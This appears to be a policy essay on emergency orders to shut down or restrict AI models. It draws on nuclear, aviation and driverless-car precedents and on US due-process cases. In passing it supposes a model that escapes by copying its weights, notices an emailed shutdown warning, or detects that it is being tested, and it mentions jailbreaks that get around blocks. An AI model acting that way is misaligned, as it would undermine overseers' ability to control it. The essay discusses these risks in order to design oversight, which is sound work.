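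Waymo has disabled freeway driving until it has a permanent remedy, but its taxis still run on city streets. A California regulator had already barred the company's taxis from freeways there. Waymo handled an earlier recall over flooded roads similarly, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it worked on the software. NHTSA acknowledged these interim limits but told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. A regulator can therefore accept a restriction quickly without treating the problem as solved.

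Waymo's record is also a reason to be careful about lifting restrictions. The company restricted freeway driving in April 2026 after cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, and again in May after seven cars entered them in the San Francisco Bay Area. It began installing new software on June 16 and returning cars to freeways on June 25. By October, cars were entering closed lanes again. The causes may have differed, but the new software had not removed the general danger.

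In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that it had updated every affected car to stop it from driving on while a school bus was still flashing its red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations it was examining came afterwards. An AI developer could similarly block only the examples testers found and leave the underlying behaviour in place, so officials should keep counting incidents for some time after a fix.

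### What it means to recall a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It can also roll the model back by replacing it with an earlier version. Rollback keeps the service running, but it helps only if the earlier version is safer. That version may have had the newly discovered capability for months without anyone testing for it, so officials should ask for the same test on it before they accept rollback as a remedy.

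Published weights are much harder to deal with. Nobody can retrieve downloaded copies, and the developer often doesn't know who has them. It can publish a safer version, but a criminal has no reason to install it. The useful measures apply to other parties. Websites can stop offering the files, cloud companies can refuse to run the model, and software makers can fix the flaws it exploits.

The Amazon case suggests how a law might reach those websites. The commission got an enforceable order against the platform that handled the goods, without pursuing each seller. The statute it used covers consumer products and would probably not cover model weights, but Congress could name hosting sites in an AI law.

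Some models fall between these cases because customers run them in their own data centres under contract. The developer knows who the customers are and can tell them to stop, but it may have no technical way to make them. An emergency order would have to name the customers as well, or require the developer to notify them and report who has complied.

### Hospitals and other dependent users

A full shutdown can itself be dangerous. If a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, or a power company uses one to schedule repairs, cutting it off without notice may cause the kind of harm the order is meant to prevent. Any assessment of whether the order is proportionate should weigh the harm it may cause against the harm it may prevent. The FDA's rule on devices in hospitals makes this comparison explicit, and the phenformin order gave patients 90 days to change treatment.

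Officials could exempt named customers, give them longer to switch, or keep a restricted version running for them. Each option leaves some of the danger in place. If a hospital is exempt, for example, thieves who steal its password can still use the system. Exemptions could also reward developers for selling to hospitals, since a company with enough critical customers would be hard to shut down.

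A sensible compromise is to exempt critical tasks rather than whole customers. A hospital, for example, could keep its prescription checks while losing access to the model's coding tools. Officials would need to know in advance which customers depend on the model and for what, because they would not have time to find out during an emergency. Developers could keep a list of these uses, and those customers could be required to have a backup.

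### A worked example

Suppose testers discover that a hosted model can write working attacks on small companies' networks. Officials expect criminals using it to cause $100 million of damage a week (all numbers here are invented), and they assume no other model would work as well for the criminals. Hospitals also use the model. Officials would choose only one of the measures, and the cost of each includes losses to customers.

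| Measure | Weekly harm prevented | Weekly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Throttling | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million |
| Blocking attack code | $80 million | $10 million | $70 million |
| Suspending all but approved customers, including hospitals | $95 million | $50 million | $45 million |
| Full shutdown | $100 million | $150 million | –$50 million |

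Blocking attack code is the best choice because suspension would prevent another $15 million of harm but cost an extra $40 million. If the costs and the percentages of harm prevented stay the same, blocking remains best for any weekly harm between about $13 million and $265 million, so the result holds even if the harm estimate is badly wrong.

The evidence needed to move up depends on the step:

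- **From a warning to throttling:** logs show that attackers need thousands of requests, and the companies at risk are not protecting themselves.
- **From throttling to blocking:** attackers spread their requests over many accounts, or need only a few requests to succeed.
- **From blocking to suspension:** independent testers get around the block so often that it prevents less than $55 million of harm a week.
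- **From suspension to full shutdown:** attackers are working through approved accounts, or the possible harm is far larger than officials thought. At the percentages in the table, it would have to exceed $2 billion a week.

The most important test here is how well the block works, so officials should assess that before refining the $100 million estimate.

The best measure can depend on how soon each one is available. If engineers need two days to build the block, officials cannot use it on the first day. Suspending access for those two days would cost about $14 million and prevent about $27 million of harm, a larger net benefit than throttling. The best plan is therefore to suspend access first and lift the suspension once the block passes an independent test. The order should specify that test in advance, along with the rate of new incidents that would bring the suspension back.

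## Orders that take effect at once: nuclear plants, aircraft and driverless cars

Regulators can more easily stop an activity that needed permission to start. US nuclear plants, airlines and driverless taxis all operate under licenses or permits, so an emergency order only has to suspend or narrow a permission that the agency gave. The agency clearly has jurisdiction, and it usually has extensive records of how the company promised to operate. In return, the company can ask for a quick review, though the speed varies a lot.

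### Nuclear plants: the "adequate evidence" test

A company can normally contest an order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it takes effect. Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, however, the commission can make an order binding immediately if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that a violation was willful. It must state its reasons, but it does not have to find that harm is imminent. Nor does it have to allege a violation, because "potentially hazardous conditions" are enough.

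The company has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. Since a full hearing can take months, the company can also ask for a faster decision on whether the order should bind in the meantime:

1. The company files a motion to set aside the order's immediate effect, with affidavits or other evidence. It must argue that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacks adequate evidence.
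2. The NRC's staff reply within five days.
3. A presiding officer decides "expeditiously", sometimes after hearing witnesses, but neither side can use subpoenas or demand the other's documents. The officer may not suspend the order while considering the motion.
4. If the officer upholds the immediate effect, that decision is the agency's final word on the point. If the officer sets it aside, the order still binds until the commissioners themselves decide.

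The commission considers evidence adequate when reasonably trustworthy information would lead a cautious person to believe that the charges are true and the order is necessary. This standard is close to the probable cause police need for an arrest and lower than what the staff would have to prove at the full hearing. The NRC (2015) also clarified that the company must first produce some evidence that the order is unfounded, but the staff must then persuade the officer that it is justified.

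For an AI system, logs and a jailbreak that independent testers had reproduced would probably pass this test, but an unchecked tip from a competitor would not. The ban on demanding documents puts the company at a disadvantage, because it has to show that the staff made an error without seeing everything the staff relied on.

### Five reactors and a sign error

In October 1978 the engineering firm Stone & Webster told the owner of the Beaver Valley reactor in Pennsylvania that an earthquake would overstress some of its pipe supports. The newer of the two computer programs the firm had used predicted much higher stresses than the older one. According to the NRC (1979), its staff repeatedly asked why the results differed but made little progress because they could not see the computer runs. They got the explanation at a meeting on March 8, 1979.

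An earthquake shakes a plant horizontally and vertically at once, and either motion can push a pipe in either direction. The older program added the two loads with their plus and minus signs, so opposite loads cancelled out. This was unjustified because the program did not track when each load peaked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the horizontal motion produced a load of +8 and the vertical motion a load of –6. The program would give a total of 2. Adding the sizes of the loads gives 14, and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a method engineers had widely adopted by then, gives 10. When the NRC first reviewed these plants, it had no specific guidance on how to combine such loads.

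On March 9 the agency learned that four more reactors depended on the same program: FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and both units at Surry in Virginia. Staff spent the next three days checking designs in Stone & Webster's offices. On March 13 Denton (1979), the NRC's director of reactor regulation, gave Surry's first unit 48 hours to reach cold shutdown, meaning stopped and cooled. The second unit was already down for repairs and had to stay down. The other three plants received similar orders. The staff feared that one earthquake could break a reactor's cooling pipe and disable the safety systems meant to deal with the break.

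The danger was serious but not imminent in the ordinary sense. In an April memo to the commissioners, *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, Kenneke (1979) reported that the smaller of the two earthquakes that plants had to withstand came about once in 200 to 400 years at a site in the eastern United States. Some pipes at Beaver Valley appeared too weak to withstand even that one. Maine Yankee stayed shut for 72 days after the order, and the chance of such an earthquake there in that time was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. An inspector applying the mining test of even odds could not have closed the plant.

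By Kenneke's figures, replacing the power from the four reactors that would otherwise have been running cost about $1.4 million a day. Neither the staff nor the companies weighed that cost against the risk, partly because nobody could predict what a severe earthquake would do to the pipes. Each region had spare generating capacity, so the shutdown made electricity more expensive but did not risk blackouts.

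There was a good case for closing the plants, since the error undermined the backup systems as well as the pipes, but a weaker case for doing so within 48 hours. Taking a week to hear from the owners first would have added a risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 at each site. Time's *A long, arduous cooldown at Three Mile Island* reported that a magnitude 4.0 earthquake struck during the shutdown. It did no damage at Maine Yankee, but it was too small to show much about whether the pipes would have survived a stronger one.

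The process for lifting the order also influenced the repairs. Kenneke noted that when calculations showed too much stress, the owners preferred refining the calculations to installing new hardware, apparently because they feared that a change to the plant would require a hearing before restart. Denton told two members of the public that the NRC lifted Maine Yankee's order on May 24. That was almost a month after the staff's best-case estimate.

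Officials dealing with AI could face a similar error if several companies built products on one flawed model. They would need the power to see the developer's actual test runs. The NRC heard of the design error in late October 1978 but did not get an explanation until March 1979. Once its staff could examine the work, they found the extent of the problem in a few days.

### Peach Bottom: when the operators are the hazard

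On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, although no equipment had failed. After a tip, the agency had concluded that control-room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, especially on the night shift. It found that shift supervisors either knew and condoned this or should have known. One of the two reactors was already shut for refuelling, so the order immediately stopped only the other.

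The agency acted because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It did not allow either reactor to restart until April 1989, two years later. Maine Yankee's engineers could rerun a calculation and compare the result with a published limit, but no such calculation can show whether a company's managers have become trustworthy.

An AI order could rest on similar grounds. If a developer had promised to monitor its agents and then switched the monitoring off to save money, officials could prove that from records, without predicting what the agents would do next. They would find it harder to say when the company had reformed enough to resume.

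### Pilots and airlines: two clocks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues certificates to pilots, mechanics and airlines, and in an emergency it can suspend or revoke one immediately. Until April 2000, no other agency could review the FAA's finding that there was an emergency, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Practice and procedures*. Congress then gave the NTSB, which investigates crashes and is independent of the FAA, the power to review these findings.

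Since then, challenges to the order's urgency and to the order itself have run at the same time, on separate deadlines. The certificate holder has two days after receiving the order to ask the NTSB to review the emergency finding, and the board has five days to rule. The board cannot extend the two-day limit, according to the copy of its rules on FindLaw. If the board finds no emergency, the order stops binding the holder while the case continues. The holder has ten days to appeal the order itself, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petition for review of Administrator's determination of emergency* (2010), and the NTSB must finish the whole case within 60 days.

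The NTSB deliberately kept the urgency review narrow. Some people wanted the FAA to have to prove an emergency by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). The board refused, reasoning that an emergency finding is a judgment that is hard to prove, and that the certificate holder could contest the facts in the 60-day case. For example, a pilot whom the FAA accuses of flying drunk can argue within two days that the charge, even if true, would not justify grounding him for two months, but he needs longer to show that the blood test was wrong.

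A 2012 law also allowed certificate holders to go to a federal district court. For emergency orders, the court must give "substantive independent and expedited review" to the decision to make the order effective immediately, as quoted in NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings*.

### The 737 MAX: waiting for a link

Regulators can ground a type of aircraft without accusing any certificate holder of misconduct. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX also crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and the United Kingdom and the European Union's aviation regulator followed on March 12.

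That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, announced that the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for a grounding. The FAA was waiting for evidence that connected the two crashes. It grounded the MAX on March 13, after refined satellite data showed that the Ethiopian plane had followed a flight path much like Lion Air's and physical evidence from the site strengthened the connection. Canada had acted on similar satellite data earlier that day. The FAA's order, which lasted until November 2020, stopped US airlines from flying the MAX and closed US airspace to it.

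Other regulators were willing to ground the planes until somebody could explain the crashes, and a rough calculation supports them. By March 2019 the MAX had made about half a million flights. If it had been as safe as a jet with one fatal crash per five million flights, the expected number of crashes would have been 0.1, and the chance of two or more would have been about 0.5%. That figure overstates the case a little, because people notice coincidences after they happen, and it doesn't identify the fault, but it was still a strong reason to suspect the aircraft.

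The FAA's three-day delay did no harm, because no other MAX crashed in that time. Its earlier decision to let the MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash was more harmful. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Because those crashes would be spread over decades, there seemed to be enough time for a software update, but the next crash came three months later.

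If two AI agents built on the same model caused similar damage at different companies, officials would face the same choice. They could probably find a link faster than crash investigators can, because they may be able to tell from the developer's logs within hours whether the agents failed in the same way. An order could therefore require the developer to hand over the logs by the next day, and restrict the model if the developer did not.

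### Cruise: a suspension over what officials saw

California requires a permit for driverless cars on public roads, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit immediately. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

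On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said that on October 3 Cruise showed officials a video that ended with the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video.

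The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to rely on the full video to inform officials about the dragging. In some meetings, a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff had not told them about the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

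Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The misrepresentation charge mattered because a regulator that relies on a company's data cannot judge the product once it distrusts the data. An AI law could make false safety information a separate ground for an emergency order, which would give developers a strong reason to point out the worst part of a log to regulators. But a hearing is well suited to resolving a dispute over what people saw in a meeting, and the DMV acted before one took place. Officials could reduce the risk of a mistake by first asking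 the company in writing whether it disputes their account and giving it a day to answer.

### Waymo: a narrower restriction

California finalised new driverless-car rules on April 28, 2026, according to a legislative hearing transcript from CalMatters. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets the department restrict a permit, rather than suspend it entirely, in response to an imminent hazard. The department can reduce the number of cars, exclude certain roads or weather, shorten operating hours, or require a person in the car.

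On November 11, the DMV used this approach to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier restrictions and fixes. Six days earlier, three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The department did not announce the order until November 17.

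Waymo stressed in its reply that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

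Waymo's published analyses have found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But an overall average is little evidence of how a car behaves beside a road crew at freeway speed, which is the DMV's concern. The findings are a better argument against a wider order, because if they are right, taking Waymo off city streets would push passengers into cars that injure more people.

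The finding of an imminent hazard stands even though no one was injured. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes eleven times in about six weeks, so officials could reasonably expect more entries within weeks, and in any of them a car might have encountered a worker on foot.

California's rules also allow the DMV to immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software. Waymo's freeway recall was still open in late November, so on a literal reading the department could have stopped every Waymo taxi in the state. It had not done so by early December, which suggests that it saw the freeway bar as enough.

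### The review clocks compared

Under each of these regimes, the order stays in force while the company objects. The regimes differ in who must decide on the objection and how soon. The table also covers the two proposed AI bills.

| Regime | Time to object | Decision on whether the order can bind now | Decision on the whole order | Who reviews it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | 20 days, normally | "Expeditiously", with no fixed limit | No fixed limit | An NRC presiding officer |
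| Aviation certificates | 2 days on the emergency; 10 days on the order | 5 days | 60 days | NTSB, a separate agency |
| California driverless cars | 5 days | No separate decision | Hearing within 21 days of the request | The DMV's director or a DMV hearing officer |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | 48 hours | No separate decision | 5 days to reconsider; silence means refusal | Homeland Security, which issued the order |
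| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10 days | No separate decision | 30 days | Commerce, which issued the order |

The AI Kill Switch Act and aviation law both set periods of 48 hours, five days and 60 days, but use them differently. In aviation, the first two periods apply only to whether the order is urgent enough to take effect immediately, which an independent board decides. The certificate holder then gets a decision on the facts within 60 days. Under the Kill Switch Act, the company has 48 hours to make its entire case to the department that has just ruled against it. The bill's 60-day period is only the deadline for going to court.

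Congress could fix this by applying the 48-hour and five-day deadlines to the question of urgency and requiring a full decision within 60 days. Finding an independent reviewer would be harder, because the United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. One option is a panel like the NRC's hearing boards, which usually combine a lawyer with scientists or engineers. Such a panel could review AI orders as long as its members did not report to the officials who issue them.

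### What does not carry over to AI

The biggest difference is that nobody needs a general license to run an AI model in the United States. A license gives officials something to suspend and a standard to apply. In 1979, the plants had to be able to withstand an earthquake as a condition of operating, and the faulty program meant that nobody could show they would, so Denton did not have to prove that an earthquake was coming. Officials who want to stop a chatbot have to establish their jurisdiction, the danger and the standard all at once.

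A licensing system for frontier models would solve that problem, but the agency would have to decide what counts as safe before granting the first license, and large developers could bear the delay and paperwork more easily than small ones. A less burdensome option is to make developers register their most capable models and accept a few written conditions, such as keeping logs and maintaining a working shutdown mechanism. The agency could then base an emergency order on a breach of those conditions, but it would need a separate legal basis to act against a dangerous model whose developer had complied with all of them.

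No US agency permanently stations inspectors at AI developers, as the NRC does at every operating nuclear plant. The NRC's resident inspectors can watch the control room and confirm within hours that a company has obeyed an order. The proposed FRONTIER Act would license outside organisations to assess very large developers' safety frameworks and risk monitoring, which would help, but periodic assessors see less than someone who is there every day. Even resident inspectors can miss problems. Peach Bottom had them, but its operators slept on duty for months until somebody passed on a tip. An AI agency would probably get more from protecting employees who report problems than from its first few inspectors.

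The last difference is that shutting down an AI model may not create a safe condition. A reactor in cold shutdown still needs cooling, but engineers agree on how to keep it safe. A grounded aircraft or a parked taxi is even easier to keep safe. Switching off a hosted model is just as clear a step, but other people may have copies, and hospitals may depend on the model.

Experts agree even less on when a model is safe to switch back on. Maine Yankee's owner had to show that stresses in the pipes were below limits in an engineering code. No comparable code states how often a jailbreak may succeed, or how many tests a model must pass when it may detect that it is being tested. Waymo's position is closer to what an AI developer would face. The DMV wants sufficient evidence that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but it has not announced a required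 number of miles or an acceptable failure rate. An agency with that much discretion can keep a restriction in place for as long as it remains unconvinced, which is another reason for an AI order to specify in advance the test for lifting it.

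## What notice and hearing the company is owed

Congress can shorten the hearings it gives nuclear plant operators and pilots, but not below a minimum that courts derive from the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property "without due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same rule to states and cities. Both amendments protect companies, but they may not protect a foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States.

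A company first has to show that the order takes something the Constitution protects. An order to shut down a hosted model would normally qualify, because it stops the developer from using its own property and keeping its existing contracts. Export controls are less clear, because the Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That holding would be a weaker defense of Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own staff.

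The government must normally hold a hearing before it deprives someone of property. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down state laws that let shops have a sheriff seize goods, such as a stove, from customers accused of missing payments, before any hearing. A customer who won a later hearing could get the stove back, but would still have gone weeks without it. An AI developer has a similar problem if its customers switch to a competitor during a mistaken shutdown. It usually can't recover the lost revenue from the federal government, which is immune from most damages claims over its officials' discretionary decisions.

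*Fuentes* also described when the hearing can wait until after a seizure. The seizure must be directly necessary to an important public interest, there must be a special need for very prompt action, and a government official must decide on the seizure under a narrowly drawn statute.

### From spoiled poultry to a suspended banker

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad, so they could destroy it. The company refused, and the officials stopped all traffic in and out of its warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods. In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the company argued to the U.S. Supreme Court that there was no emergency because the poultry could stay in cold storage until a hearing.

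The justices held that the city did not have to wait for a hearing, because anyone who ate bad food could fall ill or die. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would lose unless a jury agreed that the food was bad. The company had objected that destroying the poultry would also destroy the evidence. Officials can avoid that problem with an AI model by ordering the developer to switch it off and preserve it, so that both sides can test it later.

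The justices were much less tolerant of the attempt to close the whole warehouse over 47 barrels, calling it "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company had chosen not to press that point, so the remark is weak precedent. A developer could still use it if officials blocked all its models to make it withdraw one.

*Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) went further, because nobody claimed that the product was dangerous. The company sold Nutrilite, a food supplement, with a booklet that federal officials considered misleading. The law normally allowed only one seizure for misleading labels until a court had ruled, but it allowed more if officials found probable cause to believe that the labels would mislead buyers to their injury or damage. Officials made that finding without a hearing, and the government seized shipments in eleven cases.

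The Supreme Court upheld the procedure in *Ewing* because each seizure began a court case in which the company could defend itself, and the majority thought a later hearing was enough when only property was at stake. Justice Jackson dissented, citing the lower court's finding that the government had brought so many cases in order to damage the business before any could be tried. His objection is persuasive because a company can win every case and still lose its customers. Later decisions have examined the need for speed more closely, so officials should not rely on *Ewing* alone to justify shutting down a harmless AI product.

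*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) concerned a 1977 law that required federal officials to stop a strip mine immediately if a violation created an immediate danger to the public or could reasonably be expected to cause significant, imminent environmental harm. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Mining companies argued that they should be heard before an order was issued, and noted that officials had later overturned some of the orders.

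The Supreme Court replied that any regulatory program will make some mistakes. It upheld the procedure because the law gave inspectors reasonably specific standards and gave operators a prompt hearing and court review. An AI statute that let officials act whenever they considered a model "unsafe" would be harder to defend.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) addressed how soon the later hearing must come. New York had suspended Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. He said he knew nothing about it and passed two lie-detector tests. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, since the test gave it probable cause. But state law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterward to decide, so he could serve the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court saw little public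 benefit in the delay and required a prompt hearing after the suspension.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) allowed a much longer wait. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for conspiracy and false statements. By law, the agency had to hold a hearing within 30 days of his request and decide within another 60. The justices unanimously upheld the 90-day limit. They considered how much the delay hurt him, why the agency needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. They also held that the agency did not always have to hear live witnesses.

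*Mallen* is weak support for a 90-day AI shutdown, though a government lawyer would cite it. The indictment in that case meant that a grand jury, independent of the agency, had already found probable cause. An AI order usually rests on the agency's own reading of a few tests, so the risk of a mistake is higher and the hearing should come sooner. The proposed FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit is therefore easier to defend than 90 days would be. The AI Kill Switch Act has a faster timetable but is open to challenge because it does not guarantee a hearing on the shutdown itself.

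### Three factors and an invented shutdown

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) supplies the general test for how much procedure is due. The Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) restates its three factors:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk of taking it by mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would help.
3. The government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

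In a hypothetical case, an agency plans to shut down a hosted model immediately and hold the final hearing ten days later. Its testers believe the model can break into payment networks. A shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $20 million a day. Leaving the model online would cause expected harm of $30 million a day if the testers are right and none if they are wrong. There is a 10% chance that they are wrong and the company could prove it within a day.

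One day's notice would then save an expected $20 million, since it has a 10% chance of preventing a mistaken ten-day shutdown that would cost $200 million. If the testers are right, the delay would cost a net $10 million. There is a 90% chance that they are, so the expected cost of the delay is $9 million. Notice is worth giving here, and would be whenever the chance of a provable mistake is above about 5%.

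The answer changes if the government's interest is larger. If expected harm were $300 million a day, officials should act first, because the chance of a provable mistake would have to exceed 58% to justify the delay.

Notice is of little use to the company if nobody reads its answer, so the next safeguard is a written reply. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court held that a man had no right to an oral hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits, partly because the decision depended mainly on medical reports, which he could answer in writing. A company can likewise answer test transcripts and server logs in writing, for example by pointing out in two pages that the testers used an old version of the model. A written reply is less suitable when officials accuse employees of lying, as California did with the driverless-taxi company Cruise, because the decision may depend on which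 witness is more believable.

Now suppose the agency gives a day's notice but keeps its evidence secret. The company knows that officials consider the model dangerous, but not which test persuaded them, so it might expose only one mistake in five. The expected saving falls from $20 million to $4 million, less than the $9 million cost of waiting. In this example, a day's notice is worth giving only if the company also sees the evidence.

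Judges do not calculate like this, and officials are bad at estimating the chance that they are wrong, but the example still shows which estimate matters most. When the danger is moderate and the shutdown is expensive, even a small chance of a technical mistake justifies a short wait.

### Ralls and Hesai: what the company gets to see

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon. According to the law firm Hunton's *DC Circuit Finds Buyers in Transactions Under Exon-Florio Review Are Entitled to*, three were near restricted military airspace and the fourth was inside it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop work, and the president then ordered it to sell the projects.

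Ralls had submitted information, given a presentation and answered officials' questions, but it had never seen the evidence against it. Judge Henderson (2014), in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, held for the D.C. Circuit that this violated due process, because Ralls could not address the government's actual concerns without seeing the unclassified evidence. The government had to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it that evidence and let it respond, but could keep classified evidence secret.

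By late 2014 the government had handed over unclassified documents, but Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reported that the government still required the sale. The case shows that a company can win the right to respond without changing the result.

The D.C. Circuit took up the subject again on August 18, 2026, in a case brought by Hesai. The company makes lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless cars use to measure distance. The Pentagon put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024. That October, while Hesai was suing, the Pentagon removed it and immediately listed it again, partly on new evidence that Hesai had had no chance to answer.

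In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia found that Hesai had a protected interest because the listing harmed its reputation and made it ineligible for certain government contracts. The Pentagon therefore had to show Hesai the unclassified material and let it respond before making a final decision. It could delay these steps only with a "particularized" showing that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy.

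The Pentagon argued that a company with advance notice could hide its ownership or move assets into new firms. Garcia accepted that such a risk can justify acting before giving notice. He cited a 1974 Supreme Court case in which the government had seized a yacht under a forfeiture law. With notice, the owner could have sailed the yacht away, hidden it or destroyed it. But the Pentagon had not explained how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do anything similar. The court also refused to assume that Hesai's answer would have made no difference.

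Even so, the court left Hesai on the list because of the security concerns and sent the matter back for the Pentagon to follow the proper procedure. A developer that won on the same ground might find its model still offline, so it should also ask the court to suspend the order.

The company's choice of legal theory also matters. Four days earlier, the same court had ruled on the listing of DJI, a drone maker. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, DJI lost on due process but won because the listing was arbitrary. In *Hesai*, Garcia distinguished the two cases because DJI had argued only that the listing broadly shut it out of its trade, while Hesai relied on its lost eligibility for contracts.

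Under *Hesai*, the government cannot justify telling a company nothing about an AI shutdown merely by citing national security. The case does not settle how a court would treat a short emergency order, because the government would argue that the order is temporary and that *Hesai* concerned a final decision. *Barchi* partly answers that argument, because the Supreme Court considered a 15-day suspension serious enough to require a prompt hearing.

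### What a few hours can prevent, and what they can allow

The best argument for giving a company a few hours' notice is that it knows facts about its system that outsiders easily get wrong. Testers may have used a version that customers can't reach, or the company may have fixed the flaw that morning. The Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic based on a technical misunderstanding the company could easily have corrected. But the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim over a parallel order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

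Commerce's June 2026 letter may be another example. If officials did not know that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, they would have learned it by calling the company. Officials had reportedly raised the jailbreak with Anthropic first, but *Ralls* suggests that discussing a problem with a company does not replace showing it the evidence.

The argument against giving a few hours' notice is that a model can be copied in that time. At 10 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte file of weights takes about 27 minutes to transfer. A developer that expected a shutdown could send the weights to a foreign affiliate or publish them. A thief already inside the company's network could learn of the order and speed up the theft. If officials suspect the model itself of trying to escape, they would do better to phone than to email, because developers use their own models for office work and an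 email could alert it.

This risk varies by company. A large American developer has known premises, valuable contracts and executives whom prosecutors can reach, so smuggling its weights abroad would be foolish. After *Hesai*, officials would need specific evidence to claim that it might do so anyway. The risk is much greater with an anonymous group, a firm that has already promised to publish its model, or a company with an intruder in its network.

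Officials can reduce the risk by splitting the order in two. They can immediately ban copying, transfer, publication and deletion, then give notice of the shutdown. The ban places little burden on an honest company, so under *Mathews* it needs little procedure beforehand. The Northern District of California gives a similar example, in which the government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's funds first, before they disappear.

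The table uses the hypothetical shutdown from earlier and adds a chance that giving notice leads to a copy being stolen or published, which would cause $5 billion of harm.

| Invented example | Expected saving from one day's notice | Expected cost of one day's notice |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of copying | $20 million | $9 million |
| 1% chance of a copy | $20 million | $59 million |
| Copying ban first, leaving a 0.1% chance | $20 million | $14 million |

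The ban makes notice worthwhile again only if it works. A thief will ignore the ban, so when there is an actual intruder, officials should order the company to cut the network connections at once and should hear its objections afterwards.

### A minimum procedure for a fast AI order

No court has decided exactly what procedure an AI shutdown requires. The cases support the following steps, but the times are suggestions:

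1. **At the start**, officials order the company not to copy, transfer, publish or delete the model or its logs. They phone a named contact who can act at any hour.
2. **Within the same hour**, they send the company a short notice with the model version, the suspected danger, the measure they plan and the unclassified evidence. If the evidence includes a working attack, they send it securely to a few named engineers.
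3. **Over the next 6 to 24 hours**, the company replies in writing and its engineers speak to the testers. Officials repeat the key test if the company identifies a specific error in it.
4. **Before signing**, the responsible official reads the reply and writes a short answer to its main points. The order then takes effect.
5. **If even six hours would be too long**, the official can shut the model down first, but must record what is likely to happen in those hours and why a copying ban or a narrower measure would not prevent it. The company gets the notice and evidence with the order.
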